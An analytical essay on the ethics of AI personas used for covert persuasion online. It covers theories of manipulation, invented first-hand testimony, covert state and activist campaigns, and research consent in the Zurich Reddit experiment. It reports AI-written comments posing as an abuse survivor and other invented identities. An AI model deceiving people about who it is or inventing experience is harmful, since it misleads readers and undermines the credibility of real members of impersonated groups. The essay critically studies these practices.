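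The operator could post the argument in three ways. A labelled AI says that it is an AI and whom it speaks for. An unlabelled AI posts the same words under an ordinary username and makes no claims about itself. A false teacher posts them and adds: "I've taught physics for eleven years and watched four colleagues leave for better-paid jobs."

### What counts as manipulation?

Manipulation is often said to bypass reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, which changes what people buy without their thinking about it. None of the three speakers does anything like this, since readers can check the argument for flaws. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes a broader view. It counts a model that signals it is human as deceptive, and holds that deception and a lack of transparency "always circumvent a person's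 rational decision-making capabilities". "Always" seems too strong. A reader could check the unlabelled AI's claims against salary statistics and accept the conclusion for that reason. Her reasoning about pay would be sound even though she was wrong about who wrote the reply.

The main difficulty is defining "bypassing". A literal definition excludes guilt trips and nagging, which most people call manipulation, while a loose one that covers any non-rational influence includes dressing smartly for a job interview. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating, and that this is hardly manipulation either.

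Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts. Acting manipulatively means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal. Lying counts, and so does leaving out a relevant fact, as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations go on overheads. Because the attempt is enough, a campaign that persuades nobody can still be manipulative.

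On this account, the labelled AI is not manipulative but the false teacher is, because the operator wants readers to believe something he knows is false. The unlabelled AI is manipulative only if the operator is hiding something relevant. The fact that a machine wrote the argument would probably be irrelevant to readers who checked every claim, but few do. Most decide how much to take on trust partly by considering who is speaking, and a machine is a different kind of source from a person. A reader who knew how often the most persuasive models get facts wrong might check the salary figures before accepting them.

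Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant of its type, but it has trouble explaining manipulation through pressure. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone needn't give them any false beliefs. Noggle's account also requires an intention to lead someone astray, which AI can make hard to find. Klenk gives the example of a firm whose software tests several web designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most. If that design is misleading, nobody at the firm intended it to be. Similarly, an operator might ask a model for the most persuasive reply and never learn that it had invented a teacher.

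Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits the chatbot that Velez and colleagues secretly instructed to argue about basic income. It is harder to apply in a debating forum, where everyone knows that a reply is meant to change someone's mind. If manipulation requires a hidden aim, the unlabelled AI isn't manipulative there. If hiding how the message was produced is enough, then, as Klenk points out, any influence from undeclared AI text would be manipulative, including a hotel's description of its rooms. The false teacher hides more than how the message was produced, because readers don't realise that they are giving weight to experience nobody had.

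Some manipulation is also open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She may see what he is doing and still cancel the trip. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could reply that the father pressured her but didn't manipulate her. But Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on the example. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, so whether an operator has manipulated anyone depends on how alert the readers are. Governments might then train the public to spot tricks rather than act against the people who use them.

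Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively when they want another person to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. An operator might generate 16 replies, as the Zurich researchers did, and post whichever seems most likely to persuade. That reply may give good reasons, but the operator would have posted a misleading one had it seemed more persuasive. On Klenk's account the operator acts manipulatively, even if the reply is labelled as AI-written. An operator who chose the clearest explanation would not be acting manipulatively, even if the AI posting it were unlabelled.

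In his 2024 paper, Klenk suggests looking for this carelessness by comparing the actual message with the one the operator would have chosen if the aim were to show readers their reasons. In the false teacher's reply, that would mean keeping the salary argument but leaving out the eleven years of teaching. He also admits that the account might make every generative AI system manipulative, because such systems produce plausible text regardless of whether it reveals reasons, and that would erase the difference between good and bad uses. He does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, since parents often influence small children this way and are usually right to.

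Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move a reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse after seeing all the available relevant information and having enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it does the same to her choices. He leaves the speaker's state of mind out of both definitions because philosophers dispute whether AI systems have intentions.

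Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that higher pay would fill most of the vacant physics posts, and would say 60% after studying all the research. A reply that moves her to 55% isn't deceptive, but one that moves her to 40% or 90% is, because it leaves her further from her informed view than she was before. Even true statements can therefore deceive if they are one-sided enough. The false teacher's extra line makes an overshoot like the move to 90% more likely.

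Tarsney's definition works less well on the question of who wrote the reply. By "available" he means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, but the operator's prompt is secret. A reader who studied everything public about the account might still conclude that a physics teacher ran it. By this standard, a lie becomes less deceptive as the operator hides it better, which is a serious gap for hidden personas. Tarsney also proposes that AI-generated text should carry a record of the model and prompt behind it. That would make the missing information public, but only if operators complied.

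| Is the speaker's reply deceptive or manipulative? | Labelled AI | Unlabelled AI | False teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No, on a narrow reading | Only on a broad reading |
| Noggle: pushing beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideals | No | Yes, if it matters to readers that the speaker is a machine | Yes |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden influence | No | Depends on what has to be hidden | Yes |
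| Klenk: careless influence | Yes, if the operator cared only about what works | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Tarsney: leading readers away from their informed views | Only if too one-sided | The same about pay; unclear about the author | More likely about pay; unclear about the author |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the AI that poses as a teacher. Its operator is plainly deceiving readers, which is objectionable under any theory of manipulation or none. Whether an unlabelled AI deceives anyone depends on what readers can reasonably infer from the missing label. They can infer that a person wrote a reply on r/ChangeMyView, because it bans AI-generated comments, but they have much less reason to assume this on a site full of bots.

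According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests setting aside the dispute over definitions, identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. With the false teacher, that feature is the invented experience.

### Why invented experience is a separate wrong

Readers can look up what physics graduates earn, but they have to take an anonymous teacher's word that four colleagues left over pay. Trusting the teacher is often reasonable, because someone who was there is more likely to report the departures if they happened than if they hadn't.

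Suppose a real physics teacher is twice as likely to report colleagues leaving over pay if pay is the main reason teachers leave local schools as she is if it isn't. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that pay is the main reason should then raise her estimate to about 67%, since the odds are now 2 to 1. But the operator's model would have written the same sentence whatever the local schools were like, so her estimate should have stayed at 50%, even if pay really is the main reason.

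An invented teacher makes old reports look like a new one. An operator might reply that the model learned from many real teachers' posts, so the invented teacher only repeats what they would say. If so, the operator could write that many physics teachers report seeing colleagues leave over pay, and readers could ask how many and where. The same model would also have produced a fictional teacher whose colleagues had all stayed if the operator had been arguing the other side.

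A sound argument elsewhere in the comment doesn't fix this. The reader can't easily tell how much of her confidence came from the salary figures rather than from the colleagues who never existed, so after learning the truth she may not know what she should believe. Most of the released Zurich comments relied on invented experience like this. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that forums may increasingly contain speakers that appear to have first-hand knowledge but haven't lived what they describe and don't have to answer for it.

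### When does tailoring exploit a weakness?

Good teachers and doctors adapt what they say to the person in front of them. A model might infer from a woman's old posts that her daughter attends a rural school, and mention that rural schools find it especially hard to hire physics teachers. If the claim about rural schools is true, it gives her a reason relevant to her own life. A model that avoids jargon because it infers she has never studied economics is also just communicating well.

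Now suppose her posts suggest that she is afraid of losing her job, and the reply brings up layoffs before turning to teachers' pay. Noggle describes a similar case. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. The risk may be real, but it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit. Mentioning the risk would be fair if they were discussing whether they could afford to travel at all.

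Tailoring is therefore ordinary good communication when it helps the reader see a relevant reason, but it exploits a weakness when it uses something irrelevant that happens to move her. It can stir emotion without being exploitative, since fear is a sensible response to an accurate picture of what smoking does.

One rough test is whether the speaker could explain the tailoring without embarrassment. A speaker could easily say "I mentioned rural schools because you said your daughter goes to one," but not "I mentioned layoffs because you seem frightened of them." The test misses some cases. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

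A model can also tailor its persona to the reader. If it guesses that a reader is a nurse and claims to be one too, it gives her a false reason to trust it but no new reason to change her mind about teachers' pay. This combines tailoring with false testimony, and it is worse than choosing an example that suits her. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that worries about personalisation should now cover who appears to be speaking as well as who receives which message. Their data can't show how often the Zurich personas were chosen to match the reader.

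### Harm to people the persona never fooled

Hidden personas can also harm the groups they impersonate, even when they argue for those groups' interests, as the false teacher does in calling for higher pay for physics teachers. Suppose 100 real physics teachers write about pay on the forum and an operator adds 50 false ones. Once readers learn of this but can't tell which accounts are false, any given account has only a two-in-three chance of being real, so the real teachers lose credibility through no fault of their own.

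Such doubt may be a nuisance for physics teachers, but it is more serious for survivors of sexual abuse, whom people may already be reluctant to believe. One of the Zurich personas claimed to be a survivor. A persona can also misrepresent a group's views. Another Zurich persona claimed to be Black and criticised Black Lives Matter. Readers may take this as a sign of disagreement among Black people, who then have to answer criticism from an invented member of their group.

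Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines should explicitly prohibit identity impersonation in forums like this one. They also warn that research rules based on individual consent may miss harm to a community. They did not measure the size of these harms.

The forum also depends on trust. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) argue that people can ask a human what they want and judge their motives, but don't know why a computer is saying what it says. This overstates how open human strangers are, since they can lie about their motives too. The motive behind a persona is the operator's, and asking the persona won't reveal it. If someone asks the false teacher why she cares so much about pay, for example, the model will give a moving but made-up answer about her pupils.

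Users also spend time on careful answers, or share a painful experience with someone who seems to have had the same one, because they think a person will read what they write and perhaps reconsider. People who answered the Zurich personas usually got nothing back.

In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass as people to counterfeit money, and wanted severe penalties for making them or passing them on. He thought they could destroy economies and also human freedom, because democracy depends on well-informed citizens.

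The comparison with money shows how a persona can do harm even if nobody ends up with a false belief about teachers' pay. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote and spends it again may lose nothing, but forgery still makes money less reliable for everyone. The comparison fits the argument itself less well, because a forged note is worthless once exposed, while a sound argument remains sound even when its speaker turns out to be fake. Dennett's fears for democracy also go well beyond what the exposed campaigns have achieved. But even a campaign that persuades no one can damage trust once people learn of it.

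### What about anonymous and ghost-written speech?

People have long accepted persuasion from hidden authors. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed the Federalist Papers "Publius", and politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote. If these practices are acceptable, objecting to a hidden model may seem inconsistent.

The comparison with ghost-writing does little to justify the false teacher. A politician who delivers a speech adopts its claims, and voters can hold her to them. Nobody is accountable in this way for what the false teacher says. People also accept speechwriters only up to a point, and would object if one invented experience for a politician, such as a war record.

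Pseudonyms are a harder test, because some famous ones came with a false biography. John Dickinson, a wealthy lawyer, opened his *Letters from a Farmer in Pennsylvania* (1767) by posing as the contented owner of a small farm. This may well have won him some sympathy, but his argument that the British Parliament had no right to tax the colonies for revenue didn't depend on anything he had seen on the farm. The false teacher's argument, by contrast, uses the teacher's colleagues as part of its evidence.

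A comment from an unlabelled AI is much closer to an ordinary anonymous comment. People accept anonymity partly because it protects speakers from retaliation and lets others hear things that nobody would dare to say under their own name. Labelling a comment as AI-written preserves that protection, since the label doesn't reveal who the operator is. An anonymous comment from a person also shows that at least one person cared enough to write it, while a thousand comments from unlabelled AIs may show only that one person cared enough to generate them.

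Tarsney gives a further reason to hold AI to a stricter standard. People put up with mild deception from one another, such as a lawyer's professed confidence in a client, because they expect it and can allow for it. They are also roughly equal in ability, which limits how far one person can take advantage of another. AI can produce persuasive text in far greater quantities than any person, and may become better at misleading people without stating anything false. This is a stronger reason for labelling a campaign than for labelling a single reply about physics teachers.

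A label could do harm if readers dismissed a good argument merely because a machine wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues found little sign of this among people who read a labelled message. Some people would skip a labelled comment altogether and might miss something useful, but they are entitled to decide who or what they argue with.

An unlabelled AI is therefore hardest to condemn when it posts a single comment, makes only claims that readers can check, and uses a site with no rule against AI. The Zurich experiment met none of these conditions.

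## Can a good cause justify using hidden personas?

Someone can accept that a hidden persona wrongs the people it deceives and still think a good enough cause justifies using one. Soldiers and political activists have run fake accounts for causes they believed in, mostly before language models could write the posts. Their reasons resemble those a campaigner might give today, and some of the consequences are publicly known.

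### The campaigner's case

Suppose a health agency is trying to stop a measles outbreak. Many parents in one town tell each other on a forum that the vaccine causes autism, and the forum bans agency staff. The agency could have a model post as "Karen, mother of two" and answer each parent's fears with accurate evidence. If 50 more parents vaccinate their children, the agency may also protect babies too young for the vaccine. Inventing Karen seems a small wrong compared with these benefits.

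In *Conspiracy Theories*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) made a similar case for governments. Most people who believe a conspiracy theory do nothing about it, but a few can do great harm, as the Oklahoma City bombers did in 1995. Believers are hard to reach because they treat an official denial as part of the plot. When the magazine *Popular Mechanics* rebutted theories about the 9/11 attacks, some believers replied that one of its reporters was a cousin of the Homeland Security secretary and was spreading disinformation for him. Doubters also tend to leave groups of believers, so those who stay hear less and less disagreement.

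Sunstein and Vermeule therefore proposed "cognitive infiltration". Government agents or their allies would join these groups, online or in person, and raise doubts, either openly or under false identities. Sunstein and Vermeule thought false identities were riskier but potentially more effective. Language models strengthen the case because they can hold many conversations at once. They have also weakened belief in conspiracy theories, including antisemitic ones, in experiments with consenting participants.

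Some earlier experiments with fake accounts also support it. Munger, who later criticised the Zurich study, described one in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017). His accounts rebuked white men who had used a racist slur against other people on Twitter. The message was always the same, but the accounts differed in apparent race and number of followers. Only those that seemed to belong to a white man with many followers clearly reduced the men's use of the slur, so a false identity can have an effect that the message alone does not.

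But accurate corrections can backfire. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues had human-looking bots reply with fact-checks to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The content those users then shared was more toxic and came from less reliable sources. An agency that wants to use Karen would need evidence both that what she says is true and that she helps.

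### Misleading people for their own good

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry without their consent in order to improve their beliefs. *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* takes this definition partly from the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij. It also describes the main example in Alvin Goldman's 1991 paper on the subject, a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury. A judge might exclude a defendant's old convictions, for instance, because jurors would give them too much weight. If that is acceptable, people aren't always entitled to inquire exactly as they like, and the agency could claim to be helping parents in the same way.

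But the comparison is weak. The judge removes something likely to mislead the jury, whereas the agency adds something misleading, a mother who doesn't exist. Jurors also know that courts exclude some evidence, and lawyers for both sides can challenge the judge's decision, but nobody on the forum is in a position to challenge Karen. Goldman himself thought the legitimacy of such control depends on who has it, how far it extends and what rights citizens have.

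Epistemic paternalism also covers only part of the agency's case. Measles spreads to other people's children, so the agency can defend Karen as protecting those children, without claiming that it may manage parents' beliefs for their own good. This argument is better but requires more evidence, because a parent whose distrust of vaccines falls by ten points on a survey may still not vaccinate her child.

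### Could the agency admit what it was doing?

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued for a strong presumption against lies. Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* says that Bok compares the liar to a free rider, who benefits from other people's honesty without contributing to it. The persona Karen is believable only because most people on the forum who say they are mothers really are.

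Bok thinks some lies are justified, but the liar must first look for a truthful alternative and then ask whether reasonable people would accept the reasons for lying. Ideally, the liar also consults people with different outlooks, because liars convince themselves too easily and their victims rarely agree with them. The agency could describe its plan to vaccine-hesitant parents in another town without revealing it to the forum. If most of them objected even to a persona that told the truth about vaccines, the agency would have a strong reason to stop.

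In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter test, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it can't be made public. Karen seems to fail this test, since parents who knew that the agency posed as mothers would stop trusting her. But many acceptable plans would fail it too, such as a police raid on the mafia, which wouldn't work if the police announced the date.

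The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the result of the publicity test depends on how generally someone states the principle. "We will pose as Karen on this forum" fails, but "public bodies may act covertly when the law allows it" might pass. Without a rule for choosing between these descriptions, a clever official can make almost any plan pass.

The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat a plan. A raid would fail if announced because criminals would hide, which is no objection to the raid. If parents were told about Karen, she would fail because they don't want the state posing as their friends, an objection that is reasonable even from people who are wrong about vaccines. The raid therefore passes Luban's version of the test, while Karen probably fails it.

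John Rawls held that a society's principles of justice should be public, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that others do too. A policy that works only while citizens are unaware of it is hard to reconcile with that ideal. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so his view applies more directly to a health agency than to a lone activist.

By contrast, Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, thought that secrecy could make an action right that would be wrong if done openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have since attacked the requirement that moral rules be fit for public acceptance, and Brad Hooker defended it against them in *Publicity in morality* (2010). Sidgwick's argument requires the people acting in secret to judge well and avoid discovery, and the US military did neither during the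 COVID-19 pandemic.

### The Pentagon's vaccine campaign

Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes a US military campaign that began in spring 2020. Chinese officials had been suggesting, without evidence, that an American service member brought the virus to China, and American commanders feared that China's medical aid would win it influence in Southeast Asia. The military used at least 300 accounts on X, most of them created that summer to pose as ordinary Filipinos, to attack Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. It used other accounts to tell Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. People ran these accounts, but a language model could now write such posts.

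The officers behind the campaign thought they were serving their country against a rival that was also spreading falsehoods. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," one of them told Reuters. Sinovac was the main vaccine available in the Philippines for about a year, so anyone the accounts discouraged from taking it had few alternatives.

At least six senior State Department officials had objected to the operation. In the past, the Pentagon would have needed embassy approval for such an operation in peacetime, but a secret order signed in 2019 let commanders go ahead without it. Secrecy also kept the plan from doctors and Filipinos, who would have seen the danger at once. Hiding a campaign shuts out many such critics, and campaigners who are sure of their cause need them most.

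Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. That isn't good evidence of the campaign's influence, because many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016.

The damage to American interests is easier to see, because an operation meant to protect American influence gave an ally a new grievance. Facebook had easily identified the fake accounts in 2020 and warned the Pentagon about them. After Reuters made the campaign public, the Philippine Senate opened an inquiry, whose chair called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical". According to Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), the Pentagon told the Philippine government that the campaign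 was "misaligned with our priorities".

Exposure can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the deception. In 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination programme as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates that vaccination rates then fell by 23–39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, compared with districts with weak support. The CIA's operation was not a campaign of online personas, and it was exposed in a country where an armed group was ready to exploit the news, so nobody should expect the same figures elsewhere. But a health agency that used hidden personas would put the same kind of trust at risk.

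A rough calculation shows how much that risk matters. Suppose a labelled campaign would persuade 1,000 parents to vaccinate their children and a hidden one would persuade 1,200. If exposure would put 2,000 parents off vaccination, the agency breaks even when the chance of exposure is

(1,200 − 1,000) / 2,000 = 10%.

Above that, hiding does more harm than good on average, even if everything Karen says is true.

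Hidden campaigns also favour whoever can pay for them. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT, the main contractor on the vaccine campaign, won a $493 million contract to continue providing the military with clandestine influence services. The people these campaigns address have no comparable means of responding. Cheap language models narrow this gap for anyone who only needs text, but getting people to see the text may cost more than producing it. Democratic activists spent $100,000 on a hidden campaign in Alabama in 2017, and about 80% of the money went on Facebook advertisements.

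### If every side does it

The activists' campaign, Dry Alabama, looked like the work of Baptists who wanted to ban alcohol and supported Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the US Senate. The activists hoped to frighten moderate Republicans away from Moore, whom several women had accused of pursuing them when they were teenagers. Matt Osborne, who worked on the campaign, defended it in Pulse Uganda's *2nd effort at social media fakery is uncovered in Alabama race*, a reprint of a 2019 New York Times article. He believed that Republicans were using such tricks and said that, for Democrats, refusing to use them meant "fighting with one hand tied behind your back". He called doing whatever it takes a "moral imperative".

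Osborne was right about the incentive. Suppose each of two competing campaigns could use hidden personas to take 3 points of support from the other. Suppose also that each operation makes voters less willing to trust anyone online, which hurts both campaigns as much as losing 2 points. The table shows the result for one campaign.

| | Its rival stays honest | Its rival uses personas |
|---|---|---|
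| It stays honest | 0 | −5 |
| It uses personas | +1 | −4 |

The campaign is a point better off using personas, whatever its rival does. But if both use them, both end up at −4 instead of 0. They would do better under an enforced ban, which Osborne himself hoped for. His argument explains why activists use fake accounts while no such ban exists, but it doesn't make the practice fair to voters, who hadn't deceived anyone.

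The posts had 4.6 million views, and Moore lost by about 22,000 votes out of more than 1.3 million, so nobody can rule out that the campaign made a difference. Elizabeth BeShears, a local Republican consultant, doubted it because few voters were still undecided. The activists' own side was embarrassed. Reid Hoffman, a billionaire who had funded a similar project in the same race, apologised and said he hadn't known about it. Jones, the Democrat who won the seat, asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate and impose the maximum penalties for any violation.

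### Does the persona need to be hidden?

A campaigner who justifies deception by its benefits has to show that an honest campaign couldn't achieve them. Most of the evidence suggests that hiding the use of AI does little to make a message more persuasive once people are listening. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. If a labelled chatbot persuades parents just as well, the health agency can get the same benefit without lying or risking exposure.

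That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least 98% of the participants in every group realised that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Experiments in which researchers said that an AI was human are a better test, and most found no clear advantage. Ballot and colleagues did find a possible one on COVID-19, which an agency working on vaccines can't ignore.

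Hiding the aim seems to matter more. When the notice also revealed that the chatbot was trying to persuade people and quoted its instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points, and participants favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. But those instructions included an order to conceal the chatbot's goal. An honest campaign would not give that order, so disclosure might reduce its effect less. Hiding the aim also doesn't always help. Velez and colleagues found that secret hints had far less effect than one open conversation.

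The case for honesty is weakest when a label stops people from engaging at all, which the labelling experiments couldn't measure. Suppose 200 parents would talk to Karen but only 50 would talk to a labelled assistant, and each conversation moves a parent by 10 points. Karen then has four times the total effect, even though the label doesn't weaken the argument. This could easily happen on a forum that bans the agency. Munger's experiment points to another difficult case, where people listen only to someone who seems to belong to their own group.

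Even then, instead of inventing a mother, the agency could ask a local doctor, or a real mother who has changed her mind about vaccines, to join the discussion under her own name. A model could help her find evidence. Sunstein and Vermeule mention Arabic-speaking State Department officials who took part openly in radical Islamist chat rooms, with some success. Real people can't hold thousands of conversations at once, but the agency could use them where parents refuse to talk to a machine and offer a labelled assistant everywhere else. It could call Karen necessary only if this also failed.

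It is also troubling when a persona succeeds because a label would have driven people away. Those parents would have refused the conversation had they known who was behind it, and the Karen persona works by denying them that choice. Their refusal should probably be decisive when the false belief endangers only themselves, but it carries less weight when other people's children may catch measles.

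### Never, in emergencies, or whenever the content is true

Some people would rule out hidden personas entirely, and Dennett comes close when he calls for severe penalties for making "counterfeit people." Critics of cognitive infiltration reject at least the government's use of false identities. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, argues that cognitive infiltration is unlikely to work and conflicts with liberal democratic values. *Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts* also calls it anti-democratic.

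A complete ban is simple, and it doesn't depend on campaigners' opinions of their own causes. But its supporters must accept some terrible outcomes. Suppose a closed group spreads a false rumour that a family from a minority has kidnapped a child, and members start gathering outside the family's house. The group would immediately remove a labelled police account. A persona posing as a neighbour might persuade some members to go home, but a complete ban would prevent the police from using one.

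Others would allow hidden personas in emergencies, under public authority. Sunstein and Vermeule come closest to this position, though they don't limit their proposal to emergencies. They assume a well-motivated government that acts only when doing so improves social welfare. But they acknowledge that real governments spread conspiracy theories, and mention the Bush administration's suggestion that Saddam Hussein had conspired with al-Qaeda in the 9/11 attacks.

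The Pentagon's campaign shows that an emergency and official approval aren't enough to justify hidden personas. It took place during a pandemic, the defence secretary had signed the order that made it possible, and Congress had authorised clandestine influence operations abroad. A defensible policy would need much more, such as a published rule on when officials may use personas, approval from a judge, a ban on false factual claims, a time limit and disclosure afterwards. People could debate such a rule openly without knowing about each operation, as they can with rules for undercover policing.

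The Pentagon has since required commanders to work closely with American diplomats and has restricted operations aimed at whole populations. But its review also criticised the contractor for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. That criticism is about getting caught, so it could lead to better-hidden campaigns as easily as to fewer of them.

An emergency exception would also affect groups that never meet a persona, because once people know that officials may pose as members, they have reason to suspect anyone who disagrees. Sunstein and Vermeule foresaw this and thought it might be useful, since distrust makes it harder for conspiratorial groups to organise. On the measles forum, however, it would do serious harm. Members could accuse a real mother of working for the government if she began to doubt the group's claims, and she is the person most likely to change other parents'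 minds. Sunstein and Vermeule's proposal alone provoked some believers. According to First Things' *How to Feed a Government Conspiracy Theory*, the 9/11 conspiracy theorist David Ray Griffin wrote a book attacking it.

A third view is that anyone may use a hidden persona if what it says is true. Tovo Labs, another company active in the Alabama race, described its work in roughly these terms. It said it had set up websites for conservatives, but that all the content was "legitimate material" and its methods were "ethical".

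People who take this view must accept that true statements can do great harm. Sinovac's vaccine proved less effective than Pfizer's or Moderna's. A persona could have repeated that fact to Filipinos who had no other vaccine available, and some might have waited unprotected for a better one.

Taken strictly, the condition also rules out Karen, because "I'm a mother of two" is false. The agency could still post accurate evidence from an unlabelled account with no life story, but it would lose the advantage of posing as another parent. To keep Karen, the agency would have to argue that the outbreak is serious enough to justify lying about who she is.

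## Must researchers deceive people to study hidden persuasion?

The Zurich researchers deceived people on r/ChangeMyView to find out whether they would change their minds, not to win them over as a campaigner would, so the researchers' defence depends on what others could learn from the result. They argued that people who knew about the AI would not have reacted as they would to a real covert campaign. They also said that the risk was low, that a researcher had checked every comment, and that society needed to know what these models can do because malicious actors could already use them to manipulate elections. The Atlantic and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quote posts in which the researchers made some of these claims.

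### The researchers' defence

"An unaware setting was necessary," the researchers wrote. The comments did have to be unlabelled, since someone who reads a labelled comment is no longer responding to a hidden persona. But researchers can tell people that a study is under way without telling them which comments belong to it, or they can tell only the moderators, whose knowledge would not have changed how an unsuspecting user read a comment. The need for unaware users therefore doesn't explain why the researchers contacted the moderators only after they had finished. The moderators would have refused, but that is a separate problem from keeping users unaware. Brown University tells its researchers to distinguish deception that a study needs to be valid from deception that merely spares them inconvenience.

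Critics also doubted that the experiment was necessary. The moderators wrote that it "demonstrates nothing new". Tarsney, the philosopher who proposed a definition of deceptive AI, told The Atlantic that its main finding matched what laboratory experiments had already found. Giovanni Spitale, who also works at the University of Zurich, led one of those experiments, in which people couldn't reliably tell AI-written posts from human ones. He opposes experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge.

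This objection is only partly right, because field experiments can reveal things that laboratory experiments miss. Velez and colleagues later showed that persuasion can be much weaker in everyday use, but their participants had agreed to take part.

The university sided with the researchers and called the risks, including trauma, minimal. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, wrote on Bluesky that deceiving people without consent is not "low risk", and that the forum's reaction showed the experiment had done harm (quoted in Retraction Watch). Even if people became upset only when they learned of the experiment, their distress was a foreseeable result of the design, because the researchers always intended to tell them. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists shame, a feeling of having been manipulated and distrust of research in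 general among the usual harms.

The check on every comment was meant to catch harmful or unethical content, but the invented abuse survivor passed it. So did a comment that, according to the CMV Mod Team, accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of hundreds of "innocent traders and farmers and villagers". Comments with bad reasoning also passed. Jaidka and Ahmed used a model that labeled 43.8% of the comments as treating a vivid or easily remembered case as evidence of how common something is, and 20.4% as drawing general conclusions from a few examples. A reviewer also sees only the text, not how each reader will react to it. A comment that leaves most readers unmoved may distress someone who has been abused, and the researchers had no system for noticing or helping such a person.

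The claim about society's needs is harder to dismiss. How people respond to hidden personas is an urgent question, as The Atlantic acknowledges in an otherwise very critical article. But that doesn't mean a particular experiment will answer it. The flaws in the Zurich data left even the size of the effect uncertain. By deciding not to publish, the researchers also lost the chance to have reviewers test the evidence meant to justify the deception.

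### When may researchers do without consent?

In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives five conditions for waiving consent. The risk must be no greater than people face in daily life. There must be no other scientific method that can answer the question. The knowledge must be valuable enough to justify going without consent. Researchers must tell participants as soon as possible what they did and why, and let them withdraw their data. Researchers working within a community must also get permission from those in charge of it.

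The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, has a similar list. The older wording, in the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure*, lets a committee waive consent on four conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver won't adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
3. Researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
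4. Participants receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The 2018 version of the American rule, reproduced by Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College, adds that research using identifiable private information must be impracticable without that information in identifiable form. The rule is only a point of comparison for a Swiss study, but it is more exact than most.

Even so, review boards disagree about what these criteria require. SACHRP, which advises the US health department on research with human subjects, reported that boards struggle to decide whether and how the criteria allow a full waiver. Some of the verdicts below are therefore open to dispute.

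| Test | Source | Result for the Reddit study |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Both | Fails as carried out; arguable for comments on harmless subjects |
| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Common Rule | Probably fails |
| No other practicable method | Both | Arguable |
| Identifiable private information only where needed | Common Rule since 2018 | May not apply |
| Enough value | Hurst | Arguable |
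| Information afterwards, with a chance to withdraw data | Hurst; the Common Rule requires only the information | Mostly fails |
| Permission from the community | Hurst | Fails |

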